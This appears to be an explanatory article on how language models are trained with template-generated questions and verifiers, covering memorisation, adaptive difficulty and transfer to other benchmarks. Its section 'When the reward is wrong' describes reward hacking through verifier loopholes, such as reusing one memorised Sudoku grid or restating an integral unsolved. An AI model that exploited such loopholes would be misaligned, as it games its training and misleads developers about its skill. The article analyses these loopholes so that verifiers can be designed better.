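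Luz de Araujo and Roth used HateCheck, a challenge set for systems that detect hate speech. It has 3,728 short messages, divided into 29 kinds of test, such as hateful statements that contain a negation. These kinds belong to 11 broader classes, and the messages mention seven groups of people, such as women and immigrants. The researchers fine-tuned BERT repeatedly, each time leaving out one group of people, one kind of test or one class.

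| What they left out of training | What the model had seen | Effect of fine-tuning on the held-out material |
|---|---|---|
| One group of people | The same templates with other groups in the slot | Largest improvement |
| One kind of test | Other kinds from the same class | Smaller improvement |
| One class of tests | Only unrelated tests | No improvement |
| Real tweets from two datasets | In most runs, earlier training on tweets from one of them | Scores fell |

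The less the held-out messages resembled the training messages, the less the model gained. The drop on real tweets came partly from patterns the model had learned from HateCheck. One harmless tweet, written with a space between every letter, asked for a scholarship. The model put the probability that this tweet was harmless at 98 per cent before the fine-tuning and 1 per cent afterwards. Some of HateCheck's hateful messages have extra spaces between the letters, so the model had probably learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate.

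### Memory and skill together

Knights and Knaves puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Anna says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Anna is a knight, Ben is a knave, and if she is a knave, Ben is a knight. Either way, exactly one of them is a knight, so Ben's statement is false. He is therefore the knave, and Anna is the knight.

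If Ben says "At least one of us is a knave" instead, his statement is true, and the two roles are reversed. Most of the text is the same, but a model that repeated the memorised answer to the first puzzle would get both people wrong.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, used changes of this sort to measure memorisation. Their program generates puzzles with two to eight people, replaces one statement or part of one, and checks that the solution is different. For a set of puzzles, they define

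memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of the solved puzzles that the model can still solve after the change. A model that solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and still solves 36 of those 90 after the change, has a score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54.

A model that reasons unreliably would also score above zero. Suppose it has a chance p of solving a puzzle and the same chance, independently, of solving the changed version. Its expected score is p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25. A score well above 0.25 therefore means the changed puzzles were harder for the model than the originals.

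Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B, usually on 1,000 puzzles of a given size. The memorisation score reached about 0.5 on the eight-person puzzles from the training set. Changes to the logic lowered the models' performance more than most changes to the wording, such as unusual names or reordered statements.

The models did worst when the puzzle redefined the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth. Accuracy was close to zero, which is worse than guessing would give on the smaller puzzles. A model that ignores the new definition gets every person wrong, so the models seem to have applied the usual rule. Fine-tuning may not be the cause, as Xie, Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may simply associate knights with honesty.

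The same fine-tuning also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. GPT-4o-mini could solve almost no eight-person puzzles before training. After training on 10,000 of them with final answers but no worked reasoning, it solved 52 per cent of new ones, compared with one in 256 for random guessing. It also solved about 90 per cent of puzzles with four or five people. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved results on other sizes.

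Remembered answers can't explain all of this improvement. In one experiment, Llama3-8B got better at new puzzles even though every answer it trained on gave at least one person the wrong role. Xie, Huang and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were correct. GPT-4o-mini, however, improved only when at most half of its training answers were wrong.

Memorisation and skill both grew during training. Llama3-8B failed the changed versions of a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved, but its memorisation score rose because it solved many more puzzles. Suppose a model solves 30 per cent of its training puzzles and fails the changed version of 80 per cent of those. Its score is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it later solves 95 per cent and fails the changed versions of 55 per cent of those, its score rises to 0.52, although it has become more consistent.

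These results partly support the reply that learning a varied enough template means learning the skill. About 10²⁴ eight-person puzzles exist, so a model can't store them all, and the fine-tuned models learned something general about solving them. But the test puzzles all came from the same generator as the training puzzles, so the results don't show how the models would do on other kinds of logic questions.

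### How to detect template memorisation

Two hypothetical models, both trained on instances of the same templates, show why the choice of test matters. Model A recognises a familiar template 90 per cent of the time and applies the formula it has stored. Otherwise it uses a general skill that solves 40 per cent of questions. Model B stores no formulas, and its general skill solves 94 per cent.

| Test | Calculation for model A | Model A, per cent | Model B, per cent |
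|---|---|---|---|
| New instances of the training templates | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 | 94 | 94 |
| A mix of 60 per cent familiar and 40 per cent new templates | 0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 40 | 72 | 94 |
| New templates only | 40 | 40 | 94 |
| Training templates, changed so that the old formula is wrong | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 40 | 4 | 94 |

On new instances of the training templates, the two models are indistinguishable. The other rows correspond to three ways of telling them apart.

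**Holding out templates.** A developer can compare a model's score on held-out instances with its score on held-out templates. A lower score on the held-out templates may mean that the model memorised the training templates, or that the held-out templates happen to be harder, so it is better to hold out each template in turn.

Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) tested a model on templates it had not seen in training in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*. They trained a small network to explain, in plain English, machine-checkable evidence that a system obeys or breaks a rule. The training data had four explanation templates for each of 12 categories of evidence. When the test used the same templates as training, 90.0 per cent of the explanations passed an automatic check for false statements. When they trained the network on three templates per category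 and tested it on the fourth, rotating through all four, 82.4 per cent passed. The drop ranged from 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the category.

Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably conclude that the network learned more than the templates. But each held-out template was only a new wording for a category that the network had already seen in three other wordings. The network also has fewer than a million parameters, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a large language model would do on a new kind of question.

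A researcher can rank test templates by how much they share with the training templates, instead of sorting them into seen and unseen. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 300 tasks from 15 templates. Each task requires the model to call simple software tools in a prescribed order, with loops or branches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The last three rows come from a separate benchmark with longer tasks.

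| Test tasks | Before | After | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training templates, new values | 4.8 | 67.5 | 62.7 |
| Training patterns, unfamiliar tool names | 23.1 | 61.5 | 38.4 |
| Two templates left out of training | 7.7 | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Benchmark: same overall procedure as a training template | 30.0 | 73.3 | 43.3 |
| Benchmark: familiar parts in new combinations | 4.2 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
| Benchmark: no counterpart in training | 13.3 | 46.7 | 33.4 |

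Elkoussy and Perez take the gains on held-out templates as a sign of skill rather than memorisation. The gain on the two held-out templates was about 60 per cent of the gain on the training templates, which suggests that much of what the model learned is general. The rest may be template memorisation, but two templates are too few to tell. If answers within a template have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5, the 39 tasks from those templates give about as much information as four to six independent questions, and the standard error of the 46.2 per cent figure is 20 points or more.

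The scores before training matter in the benchmark rows because the model started much higher on familiar procedures than on new combinations of familiar parts. After training, it scored 73.3 per cent on the familiar procedures and 49.5 per cent on the new combinations, but the two gains were about the same.

Outsiders can't usually retrain a commercial model or find out which templates it trained on, but they can change a question so that it needs a different solution while keeping most of its wording. For example, the cooking question could end with "How much longer does she spend at the pan than peeling?" With Claire's 60 shrimps, the answer is 20 − 10 = 10 minutes. A model that answers 30, which the original formula gives, has probably applied the solution it already knew.

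Wrong answers of this kind are more informative than the score alone, because a model that is bad at arithmetic will give various wrong numbers, while a model with a stored formula will keep giving the number that the formula produces. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues used the same idea when they counted wrong queries that matched another query in the dataset.

A careless reader could also answer 30, and a model might skim the last sentence for reasons unrelated to its training. A useful control is to reword the changed question, with a joiner and boards instead of a cook and shrimps. If the model solves this version but fails the one in the familiar wording, that wording is probably triggering a memorised solution. If it fails both, it may lack the skill.

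All three methods work on sets of questions, and it is much harder to tell how a model arrived at a single answer. Xie, Huang and colleagues tried to predict, from the text of a puzzle and the model's response, whether the model would also solve the changed version. Given a pair of three-person puzzles, one that the model had only memorised and one that it solved consistently, their classifier identified the memorised one between 63 and 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

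## How are templates used to train models?

Templates supply written solutions for supervised fine-tuning and verifiers for reinforcement learning. A model can copy different things from a template depending on which training method its developers use.

### Learning from written solutions

During supervised fine-tuning, the training program goes through each written solution token by token and penalises the model for every token it did not expect. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of its open models, NVIDIA writes the penalty for token t as

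ℓ_t = −log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the question, y_t is the next token of the written solution, and y_<t is the part of the solution before it. If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is 0.69, and if it gave 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

For the cooking template, the written solution might be "Peeling takes 60 / 6 = 10 minutes. The shrimps make 60 / 30 = 2 batches, which take 2 × 10 = 20 minutes. The total is 10 + 20 = 30 minutes." Only the four results need arithmetic. The rest is fixed wording or repeats earlier numbers, so the model can avoid most of the penalty by learning the wording and the order of the steps. It learns the template author's mistakes just as easily, such as the early rounding in the *FinChain* interest template.

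A program or a model can write the solution instead of the template's author. *Nemotron 3 Super* includes seven tasks about long documents in which a program assembles the reasoning from rule-based steps. For *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), generators made the puzzles, but a model already trained with reinforcement learning wrote the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had a model write several responses to each question and kept only the correct ones. Solutions from a model vary more in wording, so the model being trained has less fixed text to memorise. But a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a filter that checks only the answer will keep it.

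NVIDIA extended the method to questions about company finances. It took 565 expert-written questions from the SecQue benchmark and substituted S&P 500 companies and the years 2019 to 2024, allowing comparisons only between companies in the same line of business. A language model reworded each question in up to three ways and wrote five candidate answers, and a larger model picked the best. This produced 366,243 questions with answers, about 650 for each expert question and about 5 per cent of the more than seven million examples used for fine-tuning. No formula computes these answers, so they are only as reliable as the models that wrote and chose them. The fine-tuned model's score on SecQue would also be hard to interpret, because the model trained on variants of its questions.

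### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to the same question. The answers differ because the model picks tokens partly at random. When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super*, it collected 16 answers to each of 256 questions at every step.

The model has no written solution to copy, and any valid method earns the reward. But the verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a shortcut, such as a stored formula for the cooking template, earns the same reward as sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a study of models trained on tasks from *Reasoning Gym*, argues that the reasoning a model writes before a correct answer may be wrong or may not have influenced the answer.

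In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right, which is one reason to do supervised training first. *SAT-RL* (2026) fine-tunes a model on generated puzzles, then uses reinforcement learning on logic puzzles that a program makes harder by adding variables and conditions. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses its generators for supervised training, but its programs for scoring answers could also supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

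### What an environment contains

In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues define an environment as

E = (I, P, R)

I is the input template, the text with its slots. P is the generator, which works at a difficulty level d of 0, 1, 2 and so on. R is the verifier, which gives each answer a reward between −1 and +1. Three of the environments work as follows.

| Environment | What the generator does at level d | How the verifier checks | Reward |
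|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Draws a list of about 3 × 1.1^d numbers | Sorts the list with a program and counts the x positions out of N that match | (x / N)^10, or −0.5 if the list has the wrong length |
| Sudoku | Shuffles a complete grid and blanks some cells. Grids are at most 4 × 4 at level 0 and 9 × 9 at level 1 | Checks rows, columns and blocks | 1 if the grid follows the rules, otherwise 0 |
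| Integration | Builds a random function from d + 2 parts and differentiates it | Differentiates the model's answer and compares | 1 if the derivatives match, otherwise 0 |

In all three, an answer that the verifier can't read earns −1.

A computer can sort a list about as easily as it can check one. The verifier has an advantage in sorting because it can run a program, while the model has to work in text. Zeng and colleagues don't need a model that sorts lists, and they compare the exercise to teaching a pupil to multiply by hand even though a calculator is more reliable.

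Sudoku and integration problems are easier to check than to solve. Creating an integration question from its answer guarantees that the answer has a formula, which some integrals lack (that of e^(−x²), for example). A verifier that checks the answer's properties can also accept different correct answers. Both sin²x and −cos²x are correct integrals of 2 sin x cos x, because both have that derivative, but a verifier that compared the model's text with one stored answer would reject one of them.

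### The *Reasoning Gym* library

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski and colleagues sort 102 generators into ten categories, the largest being algorithms (32), games (18) and cognition (14). Each generator takes settings and a random seed, a number that fixes its random choices, so the same settings and seed should produce the same questions.

There are three kinds of settings, and the library's version of Knights and Knaves has all three. The number of people on the island is a difficulty parameter. The depth of the statements (how many layers of "and", "or" and "not" they contain) is a structural parameter. The names are a stylistic parameter, and in some instances the knights and knaves become sages and fools. The first two kinds overlap, since deeper statements also make a puzzle harder, and the library records depth under difficulty.

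For many tasks, the hard setting mainly makes the input longer. The lists to sort grow from 3–10 numbers to 50–100, and the matrices to rotate grow from 2–10 rows to 25–50. A model's lower score on the hard setting may therefore come partly from errors in copying long inputs. One of the library's generators, named after *GSM-Symbolic*, produces grade-school word problems. It has no parameters to change, so its easy and hard versions are the same.

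Researchers build their own levels from these settings. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) trains on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who has which characteristics. It uses 1,200 puzzles at each of two levels, one with six people and five characteristics and the other with seven people and six characteristics. The test puzzles have one more characteristic.

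Templates don't always provide an unlimited supply of new questions. *LoGRA* (2026) generated 5,000 training problems for each of eight tasks from the library. Removing duplicates and problems that also appeared in the test left 4,334 for a task about putting the words of a sentence in order.

### Keeping the difficulty right

Reinforcement learning depends on differences between the answers to one question. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, none is better than the others and the question teaches nothing. Suppose that each answer is simply right or wrong and that the model has a chance p of being right, independently each time. The probability that the 16 answers are not all alike is

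1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers is almost 100 per cent when p is 0.5, 81 per cent when p is 0.9, 15 per cent when p is 0.99 and 2 per cent when p is 0.999. Very hard questions are as little use as very easy ones, because a model that solves a question once in 1,000 tries will usually get all 16 answers wrong.

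Zeng and colleagues keep questions in the useful range by adjusting each environment's difficulty during training:

1. The lowest and highest levels both start at 0.
2. For each new question, the program picks a level at random between the lowest and the highest.
3. It counts how many answers to questions at the highest level are correct.
4. Once it has enough answers (eight times the number of answers per question), it checks their accuracy. If this is at least 90 per cent, the highest level goes up by one. In either case, the count starts again from zero.
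5. If the range now covers more than four levels, the lowest level goes up so that it covers four.

For example, in one of their environments, the model gets a network of points joined by one-way links and has to find a route that visits every point exactly once. The network has d + 3 points at level d. With 16 answers per question, each check needs 128 answers. The numbers of correct answers below are made up.

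| Check | Levels in use | Points at the highest level | Correct at the highest level | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 122 of 128 (95%) | Highest level rises to 1 |
| 2 | 0–1 | 4 | 97 of 128 (76%) | Nothing |
| 3 | 0–1 | 4 | 117 of 128 (91%) | Highest level rises to 2 |
| 4 | 0–2 | 5 | 116 of 128 (91%) | Highest level rises to 3 |
| 5 | 0–3 | 6 | 119 of 128 (93%) | Highest level rises to 4, lowest to 1 |
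| 6 | 1–4 | 7 | 64 of 128 (50%) | Nothing |

Progress slows as the range of levels widens. With four levels in use, one question in four comes from the highest level, so the program needs about 32 questions to collect eight from that level. If it trains on 256 environments at once, each check takes about 8,000 questions.

The check is also noisy. Its 128 answers come from only eight questions, and answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Even if all the answers were independent, a model whose true accuracy was 85 per cent would pass about one check in 25, and the program never lowers a level once it has raised it. Raising the level too early does limited harm because the model still gets easier questions from the rest of the range.

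Zeng and colleagues compared this method with fixed difficulty by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. Multiplication problems at higher levels have numbers with more digits. The fixed ranges were levels 0 to 1, 0 to 20 and 0 to 100.

With levels 0 to 1, the model soon mastered everything, so the share of useful questions fell to zero and learning stopped. In sorting, lists at these levels have only about three numbers. With levels 0 to 100, learning never stopped completely, but few questions were useful and the model ended up worse. By the formula in the table of environments, a list has about 350 numbers at level 50 and about 41,000 at level 100, so half of this range was far too hard for a small model.

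The adaptive method matched or beat the range from 0 to 20, even though that range had an unfair advantage because the test questions came from almost the same levels. A developer could perhaps find a good fixed range for one environment by trial and error, but not for hundreds. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments together, the highest level reached after 400 steps varied across environments from 0 to 12. Training with a fixed range of 0 to 20 in every environment gave worse results than the adaptive method for all four models.

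Stojanovski and colleagues saw the same advantage with a simpler rule when they trained a model to spell words backwards. They lengthened the words whenever the model's performance exceeded 70 per cent over 20 training steps. This model learned faster than one that saw all lengths from the start, and by the end it did better even on the longest words.

Developers with a fixed set of questions can only select and reorder them. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA measured how often the model solved each question, dropped those it always solved, and moved gradually from easy to hard through the rest.

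Easier settings do not always help. *SynLogic* (2025) has 35 kinds of logic task. On eight of them, including Minesweeper, models with seven billion parameters never got an answer right, even at reduced difficulty. The researchers left those eight out of an easier version of the dataset.

Joining environments together also raises the difficulty. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pass the output of one environment to the next and use the length of the chain as a difficulty parameter. In the basic version, the reward is the share of steps the model gets right before its first mistake, so a first mistake at the third of five steps gives a reward of 2/5. In a harder version, the model has to pick the right steps from a list that includes decoys. A model with four billion parameters earned almost no reward on this version, and the researchers left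 it out of their smaller experiments.

### When the reward is wrong

A verifier can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Mondorf and colleagues compared the last number in a response with the label, a check that can do both. In the cooking example, the correct answer is 30 minutes. If a model gives that answer and adds that 30 minutes is less than 1 hour, the verifier rejects the response because its last number is 1. Claire's pan also holds 30 shrimps, so a response that ends with that number passes even if the model never worked out the time.

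A verifier that rejects correct answers mostly slows learning. Accepting wrong answers is more dangerous, because the model can learn to regularly exploit a loophole that it rarely used at first. For example, a Sudoku verifier must check that the model kept the given numbers and that the grid follows the rules. Without the first check, a model could memorise one valid grid and earn the full reward on every puzzle of that size.

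Integration questions have a similar loophole. The verifier uses SymPy, a mathematics program that lets a user write an integral without working it out. Differentiating that unsolved integral gives the function in the question, so a model that restated the question in SymPy's notation would pass unless the verifier ruled this out.

Partial credit creates a milder problem. In one counting environment, Zeng and colleagues give a reward of (smaller / larger)^10, where the two numbers are the model's answer and the correct one. An answer 5 per cent too low earns 0.60. This gives a weak model something to learn from, but it also rewards estimating instead of counting.

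Many developers reward the format of an answer too. In *Reasoning Gym*, a readable answer earns up to 0.2 and a correct one 1.0, so part of the early jump in reward comes from the model learning how to present its answers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, warns that models can exploit carelessly designed format rewards. But a verifier that requires the right format gives no reward for correct answers with small formatting errors. As a compromise, NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that also handles images, with part of the format reward for responses that had extra reasoning sections or more than one final answer.

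Sometimes the question itself is faulty. The *Reasoning Gym* paper includes an example of a task about finding the shortest path through a grid. The instructions ask for a sequence of directions, but the last sentence asks for the length of the path. The official answer is "up right right", so a model that followed the last sentence and answered 3 would not match it.

When no simple rule can compare two answers, developers often use a language model as the verifier. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reports tests of two such verifiers on 456 difficult cases labelled by humans. The first was right in 82.7 per cent of cases, making about 79 mistakes, and did not always accept 2¹⁹ as equal to 524,288. The second, which reasoned before it judged, made about three mistakes. On ordinary training examples, both were right more than 98 per cent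 of the time.

### What developers report

Several developers have used generated puzzles in reinforcement learning, mainly to improve general logical reasoning. ByteDance wrote generators and verifiers for 22 kinds of puzzle, such as mazes and Sudoku, and made the puzzles harder as the model improved. It trained *Seed1.5-Thinking* on about 10,000 of these puzzles, 100,000 questions in mathematics and science, and an unstated number of coding problems. Puzzles therefore made up at most 9 per cent of the questions with checkable answers. ByteDance credits the puzzles with a significant improvement on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles.

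The share was much larger, about a third, in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax. Its mix contained about 53,000 generated puzzles of 41 kinds, 50,000 mathematics problems, 30,000 programming problems, several thousand software tasks and 25,000 general questions. MiniMax kept the puzzles easy enough for strong reasoning models to solve at least once in ten attempts, and made them harder later in training. But when it trained the model to write responses of up to 80,000 tokens, it cut the share of puzzles because they had made the model's responses repetitive and its training unstable.

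NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 37,000 training questions from 96 *Reasoning Gym* tasks. Zeng and colleagues put the training set of a closely related NVIDIA model at about 136,000 problems. If the two sets were the same, the *Reasoning Gym* questions made up 27 per cent of the total. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), from the company Prime Intellect, used 29 kinds of logic task in training, including crosswords and Minesweeper.

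Reports from 2026 are less specific about each source's share of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists *Reasoning Gym* among 21 environments and 37 datasets but doesn't give its share. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) names more than a dozen areas. Most are practical, such as software engineering, search and office tasks, and the closest to puzzles is "inductive and transductive reasoning". *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds an environment in which the model searches company filings to answer financial questions. None of these figures comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose training mixes may be quite different.

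## Does training on templates carry over to new templates and to other tests?

Developers train models on Sudoku and Minesweeper because they hope the models will get better at other tasks. Researchers call this transfer, meaning improvement on kinds of questions that the model did not train on. Some test for it on harder instances of the same template, and others on templates left out of training or on benchmarks unrelated to the generator. Gains tend to shrink as the test questions become less like the training questions, and the studies disagree mainly about how fast.

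### Harder instances, combined skills and new strategies

Sun and colleagues control both the training questions and the test questions, so they know exactly how the two differ. Their 40 generators cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry, and logic puzzles. The questions are at about the level of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils. The tests follow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between three kinds of creativity.

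| Test | What the model practises | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Harder instances ("exploratory") | One template at complexity levels 1 and 2 | The same template at level 3 |
| Combined skills ("compositional") | Two templates, each on its own | Questions that need both skills at once |
| New strategies ("transformative") | A template that a standard method solves | Similar questions on which that method fails or takes far too long |

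In the main experiments, the small Alibaba model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct practised by reinforcement learning on 1,000 questions at a time.

The model's gains on harder questions were clear but uneven. It solved about 30 per cent of Zebra puzzles before training, then gained 61 points on new puzzles at the training levels and 53 points on puzzles one level up. In geometry it started below 15 per cent and gained 31 points at the training levels but only 8 on harder questions. For a sister model specialised in mathematics, the gains averaged 51 points at the training levels and 24 points one level up, a little less than half as much.

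Some templates showed almost no improvement beyond the training levels. For highest common factors, where the level depends on the size of the answer, accuracy at level 3 rose from 6 to 10 per cent after training at levels 1 and 2, which could easily be chance with 100 test questions. After training at levels 1 to 4, accuracy at level 5 was still 3 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also gave their questions to four leading models of early 2025, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with no extra training. All four scored near 100 per cent at the lowest levels and fell towards zero at the highest. The researchers closely examined one template, which asks for the rank of a matrix (the number of its rows that are independent of each other), and found that arithmetic slips were not the main reason for the decline. Calculation made up about 65 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning at level 1 but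 less than 40 per cent at level 7, where guesses about the answer accounted for much of the difference. Its calculations were also more often right at level 7 than at the easy levels. Current models are much stronger, so the levels at which these four failed are out of date. But the example shows that a model can use the right method on easy instances and still fail to carry it through on harder ones.

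The second kind of test combines skills. In one example, the solver of the first template sees a polygon with coloured corners and finds how many blue corners a rotation can move to places that were red. In the second template, the solver finds how likely it is that a given number of letters stay in place when someone shuffles a word, which takes careful counting of cases. In the combined question, the corners of an octagon are coloured red or blue at random, and the solver must find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a place that was red. This requires both understanding rotations and counting over 256 colourings.

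Training improved the separate skills, sometimes by a lot. On one kind of polygon question, accuracy rose by almost 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. On questions that combined skills, accuracy usually rose by 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all on those combining highest common factors with polynomial roots.

Two combinations did better. For these, Sun and colleagues repeated the training with one or both of the relevant templates replaced by others. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the combined questions.

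| Templates used in training | Matrix rank with shuffled letters | Rotated polygons with letter patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 |
| Both relevant templates | 38 | 20 |
| One relevant template, one other | 35 or 29 | 10 or 7 |
| Two unrelated templates | 12 | 2 |

The order is what one would expect if the model had learned to combine the skills, but each combined test had only 20 to 50 questions. At a score of 30 per cent, the standard error is therefore 6 to 10 points, so the rise from 30 to 38 is well within the noise and the rise from 5 to 20 is only just outside it. The fall from 30 to 12 is larger than either rise, which suggests that narrow practice can lower scores as well as raise them.

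The third kind of test needs a different method from the one the model practised. One training template asks for the number of paths across a grid with blocked cells, which a solver can count case by case. The test question has a 10 × 10 grid in which every cell of the third column except the top one is blocked. All paths must go through that gap, so they differ only in the row where they step from the first column into the second. This gives 10 paths without any casework.

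In most of the seven settings of this kind, accuracy stayed at or near zero. In one it rose by 10 points, but the model still used the practised method and solved only the simplest questions. Another setting tested matrices filled with 1s and 0s in a chessboard pattern, which have rank 2 whatever their size because they have only two different rows. Before training, the model got 70 per cent of these questions right. Practice on ordinary matrices raised its score on those by 56 points but lowered its score on the patterned ones by 30.

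That last result is the best evidence in the study that training can entrench a method, because the model had been able to use a different one before. The zeros are harder to interpret. A model can improve slightly and still score zero, and even the much stronger models of early 2025 failed some of these questions. The training was also narrow, with 1,000 questions from one template. A model might learn more flexible habits from hundreds of templates.

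### More questions or more environments?

A generator for multiplication can write as many questions as a developer wants, but they all call for the same procedure. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the number of environments matters when the supply of questions is already endless. They set aside 50 of their 400 environments at random and generated 50 questions from each, which made a test of 2,500 questions. From the other 350 they built four training collections, each of which contained the one before:

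- 1 environment: multiplication
- 4 environments: division, sorting and a number game named after Euclid as well
- 16 environments: 12 more, including shortest paths and routes through networks
- 256 environments: 240 more

They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on each collection, using the same settings. All four models were more accurate on the 50 held-out environments when trained on a larger collection.

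Each training step uses 128 questions, so in 400 steps a model would see 51,200. These could all be multiplication problems, or about 200 questions from each of 256 environments. Training on the 256 environments prepared the model better for tasks it had never seen. Zeng and colleagues conclude that adding data from the same environments is not enough, and that developers should add environments.

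One weakness of the experiment is that it used only one collection of each size. Multiplication may have been an unlucky choice for the single environment, and one that exercised more kinds of reasoning might have done better. This problem affects the comparison between 1 and 256 environments less than the comparison between 1 and 4.

A larger collection is also more likely to contain a close relative of a held-out environment. Judging by their names, the 256 training environments and the 50 held-out environments include different variants of the same three problems: the Countdown number puzzle, the Skyscraper puzzle and the problem of connecting points by links with the smallest total weight. So part of the improvement may come from practice on similar environments rather than from better general reasoning. Any random split of a large collection has this problem, which is a reason to look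 at tests unrelated to the generators.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues trained on all 400 environments. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems for more than 20,000 GPU hours, until its scores stopped rising. After another 1,100 GPU hours on the environments, its average score on six benchmarks rose by 3.37 points. A version trained for another 3,600 GPU hours on the original problems gained 0.49 points.

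The benchmarks were two years of AIME, OlympiadBench (olympiad problems), LiveCodeBench (programming tasks), BBEH (reasoning puzzles), and OMEGA-500, which draws on the generators of Sun and colleagues. OMEGA-500 therefore tests new templates rather than natural questions. The other five are closer to what a developer means by an outside test.

The gap between 3.37 and 0.49 shows that fresh material helps a model more than material it has exhausted. It doesn't show that generated questions are better than natural ones, because the comparison model received no new natural questions. A second experiment comes closer to testing that. It started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned from written solutions but had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. Two copies trained for the same number of steps, one on the environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000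 difficult mathematics problems.

The copy trained on environments scored about 2 points higher on average. It did better on programming, puzzles and two of the mathematics benchmarks, and about equally well on AIME. That is a good result, because the training questions resemble only one of the benchmarks, OMEGA-500. Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K cost about $138,000 to build, but they don't estimate the cost of their own labour in writing 400 environments by hand.

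Stojanovski and colleagues tried the same thing on a smaller scale. They trained two models with three billion parameters on their library's algebra, arithmetic and geometry tasks, then tested them on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. The scores are in per cent. The last column combines the standard errors they report for the two scores, about 1.2 points each on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Gain, points | Standard error of the gain |
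|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 | 9.7 | 0.9 |

Each of the two gains on GSM8K is a third of its standard error, so they are no evidence of transfer, although Stojanovski and colleagues call them "modest but consistent". Llama's gain on MATH could also be due to chance. Qwen's gain of 9.7 points is certainly too large to be explained by the choice of test questions. But the standard errors in the table account only for that choice, and a second training run might have given a different gain.

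It is unclear why one model gained nine times as much as the other from the same tasks, but the prompts may be part of the reason. The GSM8K prompts included eight worked examples, which show how to present an answer, while the MATH prompts included none. Training rewarded well-presented answers, so a model that had been losing marks on MATH through poor presentation would improve on MATH but not on GSM8K.

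The same caution applies to transfer between categories of the library, where the gains look larger. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in per cent, on categories it had not trained on.

| Training category | Test category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 |
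| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | Abstract grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5 | 4.2 |

All the categories belong to the same library and share its conventions for answers, so a model that learned to present its answers properly on algorithm tasks would also score higher on geometry. This probably explains some of the increase from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent. But training on logic tasks did not improve scores on games, which suggests that better presentation does not explain all of the increase.

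Transfer was weaker within categories than between them, which is odd if the model is transferring skills. After training on the other tasks in a category, the model gained 11.7 points on a held-out algebra task, 7.4 on an algorithm task, 6.3 in arithmetic and 2.0 in cognition. In games its score rose from 0 to 3.3 per cent, which Stojanovski and colleagues describe as a new capability. With 50 questions and three runs, 3.3 per cent is about five correct answers out of 150. Each category had only one held-out task, so each result measures transfer to a single new task.

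### Which kind of variety helps?

Xiang and colleagues argue that a developer can improve a model more by combining existing environments than by having another model write thousands of new ones. Their method, called RACES, builds the chains of environments described in the previous section. It can link any two environments as long as the output of one has the right type to be the input of the other. For example, it can link sorting a list to adding up every second number in the sorted list.

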